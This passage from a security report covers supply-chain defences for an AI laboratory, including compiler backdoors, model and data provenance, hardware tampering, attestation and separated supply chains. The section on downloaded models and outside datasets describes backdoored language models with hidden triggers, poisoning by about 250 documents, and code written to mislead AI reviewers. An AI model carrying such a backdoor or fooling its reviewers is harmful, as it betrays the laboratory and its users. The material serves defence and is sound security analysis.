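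### A backdoor in the compiler

Rebuilding also relies on an honest compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, argued in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, that reading source code cannot establish this. The attack he described has three steps:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the log-in program. At this point, anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the change.
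2. The attacker adds a second change, so that the compiler inserts both changes whenever it compiles a new copy of itself.
3. The attacker compiles the compiler once and then deletes both changes from the source.

The source is now clean, but the binary still contains the backdoor. Developers normally use the existing compiler to compile its next version, so each new version inherits the changes. If ten laboratories rebuild the log-in program with this compiler, they will all get the same result, with the same secret password in it.

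David Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published a reply in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 doctoral thesis. His method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from an unrelated developer. Here C is the suspect compiler, s is its published source, T is the second compiler, and X(s) is the program that compiler X produces from s.

1. Check that C(s) = C, so that the suspect compiler reproduces itself. A compiler with Thompson's backdoor passes this test.
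2. Compile the source with the second compiler to get B₁ = T(s). B₁ will not match C bit for bit, because different compilers choose different machine instructions, but it should behave as the source specifies.
3. Use B₁ to compile the source again, which gives B₂ = B₁(s).
4. Compare B₂ with C, bit for bit.

If C matches its source, s, then B₁ and C are both translations of s. They must therefore produce the same output from the same input, so B₂ = B₁(s) = C(s) = C. If C contains additions that are missing from s, B₂ will lack them and will differ from C.

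The second compiler can have its own faults, as long as it does not recognise C's source and insert the same backdoor. The attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, using one of Intel's compilers as the second, and the binaries matched.

A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source. Someone still has to read the source, and the firmware of the machine used could interfere with the test. The method also needs a reproducible build and a second compiler that can handle the source. A laboratory would probably run the test once for each compiler version it adopts.

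### Downloaded models

A downloaded model is mostly numbers, but some file formats can also run commands when a program opens them. The laboratory should open such a file on a separate machine and convert it to a format that stores only data, such as safetensors. As with software, hashes and signatures can reveal whether someone has altered the weights in storage or in transit. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing every checkpoint and verifying it before the next stage of training.

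A laboratory can rarely check a model by rebuilding it. The laboratory would need the original data and would have to pay for the whole training run again, and small differences in the order of the arithmetic would usually prevent an exact match. Reviewers also cannot read weights as they read code. If a developer fine-tunes a model on poisoned data and then signs it, the signature will still be valid. Testing the model's answers will reveal a hidden behaviour only if the tests include its trigger, such as the stated year in the "Sleeper Agents" experiment.

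The Coalition for Secure AI also suggests recording which files and network connections a model's software uses during training and testing, then raising an alert when the pattern changes. This could catch a model that an attacker has tricked into opening private files, but not one that writes slightly flawed code, because writing code is part of its normal use. The safest course is to use outside models for comparisons and ordinary tasks, but not in training the laboratory's best model.

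### Outside datasets

An attacker can poison training data without contacting the laboratory, for example by publishing web pages that data collectors will copy. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. If a dataset of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, someone who reads 10,000 documents at random has about a 2.5 percent chance of seeing any of them.

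Because of this risk, the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has the laboratory screen outside data in a staging area physically apart from internal systems. The screening also covers prompts, test questions, images, code and configuration files, because an AI model may read any of these. Files that the screen flags or cannot process go into quarantine for people to review. The laboratory also records which version of the screen checked each file, so that it can check old data again when detection improves.

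The draft seems right that reliable detection is an unsolved problem. Suppose a screen catches 90 percent of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones. In the dataset above, it would flag 225 poisoned documents along with about a million clean ones, and reviewing them at one a minute would take one person more than nine years. The 25 poisoned documents that got through might be too few to matter. But an attacker with a copy of the screen, or a similar one, could keep rewriting the documents until all 250 passed.

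The draft is also inconsistent about human review. The overview calls for both automated detection and human review of all outside data, but the detailed rules require people to review only the flagged or doubtful files, or a sample of them. Under those rules, a document that evades automated detection can enter the training set without anyone reading it.

Isolating data is worthwhile even when screening is unreliable, because a laboratory can delete a bad file from a staging area much more easily than it can remove the file's effects from a trained model. The delay also gives the laboratory time to look for sources that have changed suddenly, or to train a small model on the data first, though a small model may not show every effect that a large one would.

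### Cloud coding assistants

A cloud coding assistant sends the code around the programmer's cursor, and often other files from the project, to its vendor's servers. In the training methods team, that code may contain the technique the laboratory is trying to protect. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore bar developers who work with sensitive insights from using any assistant that must communicate with an outside vendor. Such a vendor would score 3 on the supplier ranking scale for what it could read.

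An AI laboratory can replace the cloud service more easily than most companies can, by running one of its own models inside the compartment. This keeps the code inside the compartment, but the model's suggestions still need review. AI models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register one of those names on PyPI and wait for someone to install it. An allow-list would block the installation because nobody would have approved the package.

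### What AI adds to review

AI models have made accidental flaws in open-source code much easier to find. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to examine 281 projects and collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms checked 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or about 91 percent. By 22 May 2026, only 97 fixes had reached the projects' code, which Anthropic attributed to a shortage of people to check the findings.

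Unfiltered reports are less reliable. In NYU's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos says that AI tools did better than expected at finding and patching complex flaws, but he calls many AI-generated bug reports "a lot of junk". A laboratory can avoid part of the queue by checking Fastload with a model and fixing its own copy. Deliberate backdoors are harder to find because they are designed to look harmless. Thiergart and colleagues also warn of code written to mislead the AI models that review it.

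Formal verification can rule out some kinds of flaw. Someone states a property of the program precisely, and a small checking program confirms a mathematical proof that the property holds for every input the statement covers. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs, written by Anthropic's Claude models, for 123 open-source libraries. The project took a few weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such work used to take experts years.

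The team turned existing fuzz tests into statements about the compiled programs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that, for any input under 64 megabytes, each program will exit normally without a crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code). *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. It adds that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

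Because the proofs are about machine instructions, they do not depend on the compiler being honest. If a compiler had inserted something that could crash the program, the proof would have failed. But the proofs leave a lot uncovered:

- They apply to 239 entry points (the functions that the tests call), and a program may use the same library in other ways.
- They assume a single-threaded program on a model of a RISC-V processor, while most AI clusters use x86 or Arm processors and therefore run different binaries.
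- Some apply only to code that Claude had repaired, so a laboratory with the old version does not benefit.
- They do not rule out a backdoor. A library that copied a training recipe to an outside server and then exited normally could still satisfy the no-crash property.

Other teams are working on some of these gaps. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents a proof covering a whole Linux process running an x86 program, and notes that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved stronger properties, including secrecy and authentication, for the unmodified library behind the Signal messaging app. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust.

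That is 250 times less to read, but a mistake in those lines could result in a valid proof of the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the hard part is now choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. Their company sells this kind of work, but the Anthropic proofs support the point. A laboratory would do best to start with small libraries that read untrusted files and rarely change. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask for formally verified cryptography at ISL4, where feasible, and formally verified system software for sensitive workloads at ISL5. AI-written proofs make both requirements more realistic.

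### Delaying updates or patching quickly

A 14-day wait keeps out some malicious releases, but it also leaves known flaws open during that time. Anthropic reports the flaws it finds to maintainers privately and gives them time to issue a fix before it publishes the details (*About this dashboard*, 2026). Once the fix is public, though, anyone can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and AI speeds this up. Anthropic acknowledges that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

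The laboratory can let ordinary updates wait and handle security fixes separately. For an urgent fix to Fastload, a reviewer reads only the changed lines, tests them on the separate machine and approves them within a day or two. Copying only those lines into the version the laboratory has already vetted (backporting) is safer still, because it leaves out everything else in the new release. An attacker may present a malicious release as an urgent fix, so the reviewer should first confirm the flaw with a second source, such as a public vulnerability database.

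The right delay before installing an update also depends on where the software runs. Suppose that in any two weeks a package has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a malicious release, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that attackers start exploiting a newly published flaw in it. On an internet-facing server, waiting is then ten times as risky as updating. If attackers can reach only one in 50 of those flaws on an isolated cluster, the risk from waiting falls to 1 in 50,000, which is lower than the risk from updating, so the cluster should wait. A laboratory will rarely know the real figures, but internet-facing servers should usually get fixes first.

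## Buying hardware and checking it on arrival

Every software check described so far runs on a machine that someone else built. If an attacker has altered the machine, a package with a clean review and a correct hash can still leak the data it processes. The example laboratory owns 20,000 accelerators, and its staff did not see any of them being made.

Engineers can compare two copies of a program in seconds by hashing them, but checking a chip's circuits means examining them under an electron microscope, which normally destroys the chip. Laboratories therefore rely mostly on indirect evidence, such as shipping records, firmware versions and signed reports from the chip itself.

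### From design to disposal

An accelerator passes through many companies before it reaches the rack, and through a few more afterwards.

| Stage | Who could alter it | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The chip designer's staff, or suppliers of design software and ready-made circuits | Review of the design files by a separate team |
| Fabrication | The chip factory, one of its engineers, or someone who intercepts the design files | Microscope images of the chip compared with its design |
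| Packaging | The firm that joins the chip to its memory and seals them together | X-rays and electrical tests |
| Server assembly | The board maker, the assembler or a parts supplier | Photographs and X-rays compared with a reference board, and firmware hashes |
| Shipping | Carriers, warehouses, customs services or an intelligence agency | Damaged or replaced seals, gaps in the tracking record, firmware hashes |
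| Installation | Technicians and data centre staff | Camera recordings, work logs, a fresh attestation |
| Repair | Technicians and suppliers of spare parts | Serial numbers, and the same checks as for a new unit |
| Disposal | Recyclers and resellers, who could read leftover data or resell an altered unit | Destruction records that a laboratory employee has witnessed |

An attacker who alters a chip design or a factory's production files can affect thousands of chips, but usually can't tell which customers will get them. Intercepting a delivery gives access to only a few units, but the attacker knows where they are going and can tailor the implant to the customer.

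There is little public evidence of tampering in factories. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and nobody has since shown an altered board publicly. The lack of confirmed cases is only slightly reassuring, because few customers look for implants and one that found an implant might not disclose it.

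IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 experts, lists cables, cooling and power systems, as well as accelerators, among the equipment that attackers may alter before installation. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for NIST, adds that intense demand for AI hardware has left its supply chain concentrated and poorly secured. A laboratory that has waited a year for its servers will find it hard to send a suspicious batch back.

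### Features to request before the design is final

A chip designer fixes the circuits at tapeout, when it sends the finished design to the factory. Firmware updates can change how the chip uses its circuits, but they can't add an encryption engine or a protected place to store keys. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want laboratories to state their security requirements while the designer is still choosing the architecture. If a new accelerator takes three years to go from architecture to delivery, a laboratory that wants chips with these protections in 2029 would have to state its requirements by 2026.

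Their draft for SL5 has five main requirements for accelerators that handle the most sensitive models:

- A hardware root of trust, which is a small protected circuit that holds the chip's identity key and checks the first firmware to run. The factory can set the key permanently by blowing microscopic fuses.
- Memory closed to the host, the server's ordinary processor and operating system. The accelerator decides what the host may read, so an intruder who controls the whole server still can't copy the weights out of the accelerator's memory.
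- Encrypted links between accelerators, so that someone who taps a cable gets only scrambled data.
- Attestation, a cryptographic proof of which device this is and which software it started with.
- Tamper protection around the computing cores and memory, where data has to be unencrypted while the chip works on it. A chip that detects an attack may respond by erasing its secrets.

The accelerator has to withdraw the host's access to the closed memory before it decrypts incoming data, and encrypt the results before it restores that access. If it did either step late, even by a fraction of a second, a compromised host could copy the unencrypted data.

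The draft also has accelerators accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This stops an intruder on the server from replacing the firmware, but a state that stole the manufacturer's signing key, or legally forced the manufacturer to use it, could produce firmware that every chip would accept.

The example laboratory has little influence over a designer that sells millions of accelerators a year, but it can request security features jointly with other laboratories and the large cloud providers, which all want much the same protection. The acceptance criteria in its purchase contract should let it return chips that lack these features.

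### What Blackwell lacks and what Rubin adds

NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators fall short of these requirements. They support confidential computing, which protects data from the owner and operating system of the machine that processes it. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that a protected area inside the server's main processor (a trusted execution environment), rather than the accelerator itself, controls Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks. A flaw in another company's processor can therefore undo these protections.

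This dependence is a practical problem. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described a device, built for less than $1,000, that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract attestation keys from Intel's protected environment, and showed that an attacker could use such keys to defeat the confidential computing on NVIDIA's accelerators as well. Attaching the device requires physical access to the server, and vendors generally exclude physical attacks from the threats their designs cover. For a laboratory that expects a state to bribe a data centre technician, a physical attack is one of the likelier threats.

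The draft also identifies a gap that affects current accelerators generally. A compromised host may be able to combine operations that are harmless on their own, for example by having the accelerator copy weights into an area meant for results and then export the results. One possible remedy is for the accelerator's firmware to check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Another is for the laboratory to merge many operations into one large program and verify that the program leaks nothing. This does not require the chip maker's help, but it gives the laboratory's own engineers more work.

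NVIDIA's newer platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, joins 72 accelerators and 36 processors in one rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every connection between them and is the first platform to offer confidential computing across a whole rack. NVIDIA says the platform is in full production and, in *Confidential AI Solutions*, promises hardware-rooted attestation for Rubin, Blackwell and the older Hopper generation.

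Encrypting the connections meets one of the five requirements and makes it much harder to tap the rack. It does not show that each accelerator can block the host's access on its own, or that the chip would stay secure if someone opened it. A buyer should ask NVIDIA about both in writing. VentureBeat also suggests that customers can now verify security cryptographically instead of trusting contracts with cloud providers. This is true of some promises, but the customer then has to trust NVIDIA, which designed the chip and certified its keys.

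### How attestation works

Suppose the laboratory wants to load weights onto a newly installed accelerator. Before it sends anything, a checking server that the laboratory controls goes through these steps with the device:

1. During manufacture, the maker gives the accelerator a secret key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the accelerator starts, unchangeable code in the root of trust hashes the first piece of firmware, checks its signature, records the hash and runs it. That firmware does the same for the next piece, and so on.
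3. The checking server sends the accelerator a random number.
4. The accelerator signs the random number and the recorded hashes with its secret key, and sends them back.
5. The checking server confirms that the certificate comes from the maker, that the signature matches and that the random number is the one it just sent. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer.
6. The server compares the hashes with the laboratory's list of approved firmware. If they match, it releases the key that decrypts the weights.

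The exchange takes seconds, so the laboratory can run it on all 20,000 accelerators and repeat it after every restart. It would expose a counterfeit without a genuine key, or a unit given old or altered firmware during shipping. The laboratory should also ask the maker to send a list of the devices in the order separately from the goods. Without that list, an attacker could swap an accelerator for another genuine one they had physically altered, and it would pass.

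Attestation can't reveal a backdoor added to the chip at the factory because the hashes cover only software. If the factory adds a circuit that leaks data, the accelerator still has its genuine key, runs the approved firmware and signs correct hashes. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can change the chip during manufacturing can bypass all the other protections. A spy device soldered onto the board beside the accelerator may not appear in the hashes either.

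Attestation also covers only what the device loaded at startup. If an attacker later exploits a flaw in approved firmware, the recorded hashes stay the same.

### Comparing a chip with its design

The most direct way to find a factory backdoor is to photograph the chip's circuits and compare them with the design files. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this method on four chips that one of them had designed and had manufactured, each from a different generation of technology. The older chips had larger features.

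Nobody could add a backdoor to the finished chips, so the red team changed the design files instead. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, this created the same kind of mismatch between chip and design as real tampering would. For each chip, the red team made ten small changes to the design's logic cells, the blocks of transistors that each do one simple operation. In four places the chip had a logic cell where the altered design showed only filler, and in the other six it had a different cell from the one in the altered design.

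The blue team did not know where the changes were. It milled away the package, etched off the silicon from the back and took thousands of pictures with a scanning electron microscope. Software then aligned the pictures with the design and compared them cell by cell.

| Feature size (nanometres) | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
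| 65 | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough to check by hand. The three changes it missed were all cell replacements on the chip with the smallest features, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row. The team expected a cleaner laboratory and better microscopes and software to improve the result.

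*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same pictures, supports part of this. It compared the positions of the tiny vertical connections inside each cell and found all 40 changes. But the red team had chosen its changes at random, and a real attacker would choose cells that look alike. On the 28-nanometre chip, the researchers found five pairs of cells that do different things but have connections in identical positions. In most such pairs, one cell gives the opposite output from the other.

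Dorschel and colleagues altered the design of a small open-source processor to show what an attacker could do with these pairs. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version made the processor treat every program as if it had full privileges. They did not manufacture the altered chip, but the swapped cells would look the same as the originals in pictures like those from the earlier study. They doubt that sharper pictures alone would solve the problem. More expensive methods that show how the factory chemically treated the silicon might distinguish some of the pairs.

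One remedy, which only the chip designer can apply, is to tell the design software to avoid the nine cell types involved. When the researchers did this, the chip became 0.013 percent larger and used 0.022 percent more power. With those cells excluded, an attacker who swapped a cell would have to use one that looked different. Like the other protective features, this has to be done before tapeout, so a laboratory could add it to its list of requests. It would not help against a dishonest designer, since both studies assume that the original design is clean.

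### What chip inspection costs

The inspection destroys the chip and requires specialists and an electron microscope. It covered slightly less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip, while a large accelerator chip measures about 800 square millimetres. Imaging one accelerator chip at the same speed would take about 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years without a break, and cost $3 million at an assumed $100 an hour for the microscope. Microscopes made for this job are faster, but accelerators have much smaller features than any of the four test chips, so they need more detailed images.

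The laboratory also doesn't have the design files, and NVIDIA is unlikely to give its most valuable secrets to a customer. Comparing several accelerators with one another wouldn't reveal a change that the factory had made to all of them. It is more realistic to ask the designer to inspect chips from each production run while an independent expert watches. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme, which vets chip factories, is generally open only to companies working on government contracts.

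This kind of inspection needs few samples. A factory prints circuits through masks, which work like stencils, so a change to a mask appears in every chip printed with it. Inspecting one chip could therefore reveal a change to the whole run, unless the attacker used a second set of masks for some of the chips.

Electrical tests are quicker and can leave the chip intact. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes screening methods that measure each chip's electrical behaviour, such as its power use, and look for chips that differ from the rest. These methods can detect counterfeits, recycled parts and some added circuits. They may miss a few extra cells that stay inactive until a rare signal triggers them, because among billions of transistors these may change the power use too little to measure.

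### Interception on the way to the customer

Interdiction means intercepting goods in transit to alter them before delivery, and there is good evidence that states do it. In January 2015 the German magazine Der Spiegel published a 2010 internal newsletter from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In it, a manager described how staff diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installed implants called beacons, repacked the equipment and sent it on to the customer. Photographs from the newsletter show staff carefully opening a box from the network equipment maker Cisco. The journalist Glenn Greenwald had published these photographs in 2014.

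In one case, the NSA altered devices on their way to Syria's state telecommunications company, which planned to use them in the country's internet backbone. An implanted beacon first contacted the agency several months later. The NSA then found that the country's mobile phone network used the same backbone, which gave it more access than it had expected. Cisco said in 2015 that it had begun shipping some sensitive orders to addresses unconnected with the customer.

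The newsletter was written by people who did the work, so it is much stronger evidence than the report about Supermicro. It also shows what a laboratory has to defend against. The customer received genuine Cisco equipment in its proper packaging, so checks on the supplier's ownership and security would have found nothing wrong. Like the SolarWinds code, the beacon would probably have sent nothing during a short network test.

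An isolated cluster would stop such an implant from contacting its controllers, unless the implant had its own radio or another device carried its messages. The laboratory can also make interception harder and more visible:

- Use numbered seals, photograph each one at the factory and send the pictures separately from the goods.
- Have two people accompany the most sensitive shipments, and investigate any unexplained stop.
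- Compare each opened unit with photographs and X-rays of a reference unit from the factory.
- Read the firmware directly from its memory chip with an external reader, because altered firmware can give a false answer when asked for its own hash.

Seals alone are weak evidence, since an agency that can repack a router convincingly can probably copy a seal. Using seals and also opening some of the units is harder to defeat, particularly if the attacker doesn't know which units the laboratory will open. Thiergart and colleagues also propose that the laboratory test a sample of accelerators before accepting the delivery. Engineers would try to read protected memory from the host and to load unsigned firmware, and they would check that attestation gives a valid proof.

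### How many units to inspect

Suppose the laboratory opens, photographs and X-rays 300 of its 20,000 accelerators, which takes three hours each, or about half of one person's working year. If an attacker has altered *k* units and the inspection always recognises an altered one, the chance of finding at least one is roughly:

1 − (1 − 300/20,000)ᵏ

For 200 altered units, this is 1 − 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If inspectors recognise only half of the altered units they examine, the 300 in the formula becomes 150.

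| Altered units | Chance of finding one if inspection always works | Chance if inspection misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | 78% |
| 20 | 26% | 14% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.75% |

A clean sample of 300 is therefore good evidence that an attacker has not altered 1 percent or more of the delivery, but almost no evidence against a single implant. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single altered unit, the laboratory would have to inspect 19,000 accelerators, which would leave it with 1,000 if the inspection method destroyed them.

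These figures also depend on choosing the units at random. Opening four complete racks of 72 accelerators would be easier and would cover nearly the same number of units, but if the attacker had altered every accelerator in three racks and none elsewhere, the chance of opening one of those racks would be only about 4 percent. The laboratory should draw serial numbers from the whole delivery, and do so after the goods arrive, so that nobody at the supplier or carrier can make sure the chosen units are unaltered.

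Sampling works for bulk tampering, such as a batch of counterfeit parts or a compromised assembly line, but not for a targeted implant, which a state that intercepts a particular delivery would probably use. Against such an implant, it is more effective to run quick checks on every unit, such as attestation and reading the firmware, and to limit what one bad machine can reach. The laboratory can also assign servers to compartments by lottery after delivery. If 400 of the 20,000 accelerators go to the training methods compartment, an attacker who has altered one has a 2 percent chance of getting it there.

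### Firmware beneath the operating system

A server's management controller deserves particular attention because, as Guo and Tomlinson explain, it runs independently of the operating system and can install firmware updates, change start-up settings and decide how the machine boots. Malicious firmware can survive when administrators reinstall the operating system or replace the drives, so a technician may wipe a compromised server and return it to service while the attacker still has access.

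These controllers often have serious flaws. In July 2026, Plumb (2026) reported that researchers had found more than 36,000 controllers on the open internet with a flaw first known 13 years earlier (*A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*). The following month, the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others (TechRadar, *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*). Its scans found 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet and another 120,000 on internal networks.

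A laboratory can avoid the simplest of these attacks by putting the controllers on a separate network with no internet connection. It should also stop them from contacting one another, or one altered server could attack the rest. Some laboratories may prefer OpenBMC, open-source firmware for these controllers, because they can read the code and build their own copy, but it still needs patching. In September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) announced that runZero had found critical flaws in OpenBMC that let an attacker bypass the log-in and gain higher privileges.

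The most serious recent flaw was in UEFI, the firmware that prepares a server's hardware and starts its operating system. Most server makers base their UEFI firmware on a shared open-source project, TianoCore EDK II. *Une faille d'exécution de code dans le firmware UEFI menace la plupart*, an October 2026 article on the French technology site Developpez, reports that the flaw is 16 years old and has a severity score of 9.5 out of 10. Researchers from Anthropic and Google discovered the flaw, which lets an attacker run malicious code before the operating system and the usual security software start.

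Machines that boot over a network are most at risk, according to ServerNews' *В UEFI найдена критическая уязвимость* (2026). Large clusters often boot this way so that one central server can give thousands of machines the same operating system. ServerNews also lists AMI, Insyde and Phoenix, three firms that write firmware for server makers, among the users of the shared code. A server maker that buys from two of them may think it has independent suppliers when both rely on the same flawed code.

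A fix was already available when Fadilpašić (2026) reported the flaw in *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable*. But the fix normally has to pass from the shared project to the firmware company, then to the server maker and then to the customer, and each has to test it. Meanwhile, the laboratory can turn off network booting where it doesn't need it and tightly restrict access to the boot network elsewhere.

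Attestation might not reveal an attack through this flaw, because the vulnerable firmware is genuine and has a correct hash and a valid signature. An attacker who takes control of it while it is running could record the hash of the approved operating system and then load a different one. Attestation is more useful once the corrected firmware arrives, because the laboratory can then remove the old version from its approved list, and any server still running it will fail the check.

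### Repair and disposal

Most of the effort goes into the first delivery, but new parts keep arriving for as long as the cluster runs. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in large AI data centres fails every day, and sometimes every hour. If the example laboratory replaces 5 percent of its accelerators a year, about 19 new ones arrive each week. A technician under pressure to restart a training run may install a spare without checking it. An attacker may find it easier to supply an altered unit as a spare than to get one into the original order.

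The laboratory can keep a stock of spares it has already inspected and program the checking server to withhold weights from any device not on the approved list. It can open and X-ray all 19 replacements each week in about 57 hours of work. This is much better than sampling, which is all it can manage for the original delivery.

Some apparent faults may be sabotage. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip gives wrong answers without any error message. A backdoor that occasionally corrupted a calculation would look much the same. The laboratory can regularly run problems with known answers on every accelerator and record which units fail. If the failures were concentrated in one research team's machines, the laboratory would have reason to send a failed unit for close inspection instead of returning it for a refund.

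Returning a faulty unit lets outsiders study it. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but data on drives and firmware chips remains, as do stored keys. Before a unit leaves the building, the laboratory should remove and destroy the drives, erase the keys and cancel the device's entry on the approved list. For machines that have held the laboratory's best model, it may be safer to give up the warranty and shred the whole board. At an assumed $40,000 per accelerator, destroying 100 a year would cost $4 million, so the laboratory might shred boards only from its most sensitive compartments.

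## Using separate supply chains for separate research

Checks on software and hardware will miss some attacks, so a laboratory also has to limit the damage from those that get through. If two compartments use the same servers, cloud account and update service, one corrupted product can expose both. Using different suppliers may confine the damage to one compartment, but it also gives an attacker more suppliers to try. Whether separation is worthwhile depends mainly on what the compartments hold.

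### What RAND proposes at ISL5

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce separate supply chains at ISL5, and only for the most sensitive compartments. The separate chains use different vendors, manufacturing sources, cloud accounts or deployment pipelines (the systems that build, test and install software). By then the laboratory has met ISL4, under which it removes as many as it can of the databases, file systems and services shared by sensitive compartments.

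It is unclear how much separation they mean. The "or" in that list would let a laboratory qualify by opening a second account with the same cloud provider. Elsewhere they describe separate purchasing channels, vendors and pipelines together, and their ALPINE and SUMMIT scenario has no shared supply chain. This matters because each kind of separation stops different attacks.

| What the compartments separate | Attack that it confines | Attack that still reaches both |
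|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts | Theft of one account's keys | A break-in at the provider |
| Deployment pipelines | Tampering with one build server | A malicious release of a package that both install |
| Vendors | A corrupt vendor or a bad update | A flaw in a part that both vendors buy |
| Manufacturing sources | Tampering at one factory | A backdoor in a design that both factories use |

### Two products in series

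Laboratories also use two suppliers to protect the same data twice. Thiergart and colleagues require each network link between buildings to have at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers. The second encryptor encrypts the traffic again, so an attacker who can defeat only one still sees scrambled data. This follows the NSA's "Rule of Two".

If an attacker has a 20 percent chance of defeating any one encryptor, adding a second, independent encryptor lowers the chance of reading the traffic to 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). The main drawback is that the link stops working if either device fails. By contrast, when separate compartments use separate supply chains, an attacker who defeats one chain gets that compartment's secrets straight away, and only the other compartment is still safe.

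The NSA uses two layers of encryption in its programme for protecting classified data with commercial products. According to an NSA fact sheet, this is meant to ensure that an attacker who breaks one cryptographic implementation can never open both layers. The agency used to require two manufacturers, but the NSA's *CSfC Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that one may now supply both layers if it shows that they are independent enough. The manufacturer must document any cryptographic hardware, operating systems, cryptographic libraries and development teams that the two products share, and show that the supply chain risk is no greater than with two vendors.

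The NSA still accepts products from two manufacturers as independent layers without this comparison, although each product goes through its own supply chain assessment. This seems too lenient, because competing manufacturers can build on the same open-source library or buy the same chip. A laboratory should ask about all four areas whenever it relies on two suppliers being independent.

### The odds for two compartments

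Suppose an attacker has a 20 percent chance of compromising any one supply chain, a figure invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The table compares three ways of supplying two compartments.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing both | Chance of losing at least one | Expected number lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared chain | 20% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Two independent chains | 4% | 36% | 0.40 |
| Two chains with a common component | 8.8% | 39.2% | 0.48 |

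With independent chains, the attacker gets into both compartments 4 percent of the time (0.2²) and neither 64 percent of the time (0.8²), so the chance of losing at least one is 36 percent. Separating the chains makes a loss more likely but usually smaller, and the expected number of compartments lost stays at 0.4.

The last row adds a component that both chains rely on, such as the same firmware, with its own 5 percent chance of compromise. Engineers call this kind of event a common-cause failure: one event that defeats several safeguards or supply chains that were meant to be independent. The laboratory loses both compartments if the common component fails, or if it holds but both chains fail separately:

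0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.088

The chance of losing at least one is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.36, or about 39 percent. A single shared chain with the same component would lose both compartments 24 percent of the time. Separation still helps, but the common component now accounts for more than half of the remaining risk of losing both.

The laboratory would reduce its risk more by removing the common component than by halving the risk in each separate chain. Halving the risk in each chain, from 20 to 10 percent, would lower the chance of losing both from 8.8 to about 6 percent. Removing the common component would lower it to 4 percent.

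### When separation pays and when it does harm

Let the loss of one compartment cost 1 unit and the loss of both cost *L* units. With a shared chain, the expected cost is 0.2*L*. With two independent chains, there is a 32 percent chance of losing exactly one compartment and a 4 percent chance of losing both:

expected cost = 0.32 + 0.04*L*

This is lower than 0.2*L* only when *L* is greater than 2. The same threshold applies whatever the chance of compromise, provided it is equal for both chains. Separation is therefore worthwhile when losing both compartments is more than twice as bad as losing one, by enough to cover the extra expense.

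The example laboratory's training methods and data selection compartments probably meet this condition. A thief with both could build a similar model much sooner than a thief with only the training methods, who would still have to work out what data to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly say that compartments in general are meant to keep an attacker from learning enough to replicate the developer's capabilities. If losing both compartments is five times as bad as losing one, separation cuts the expected harm from 1 to 0.52.

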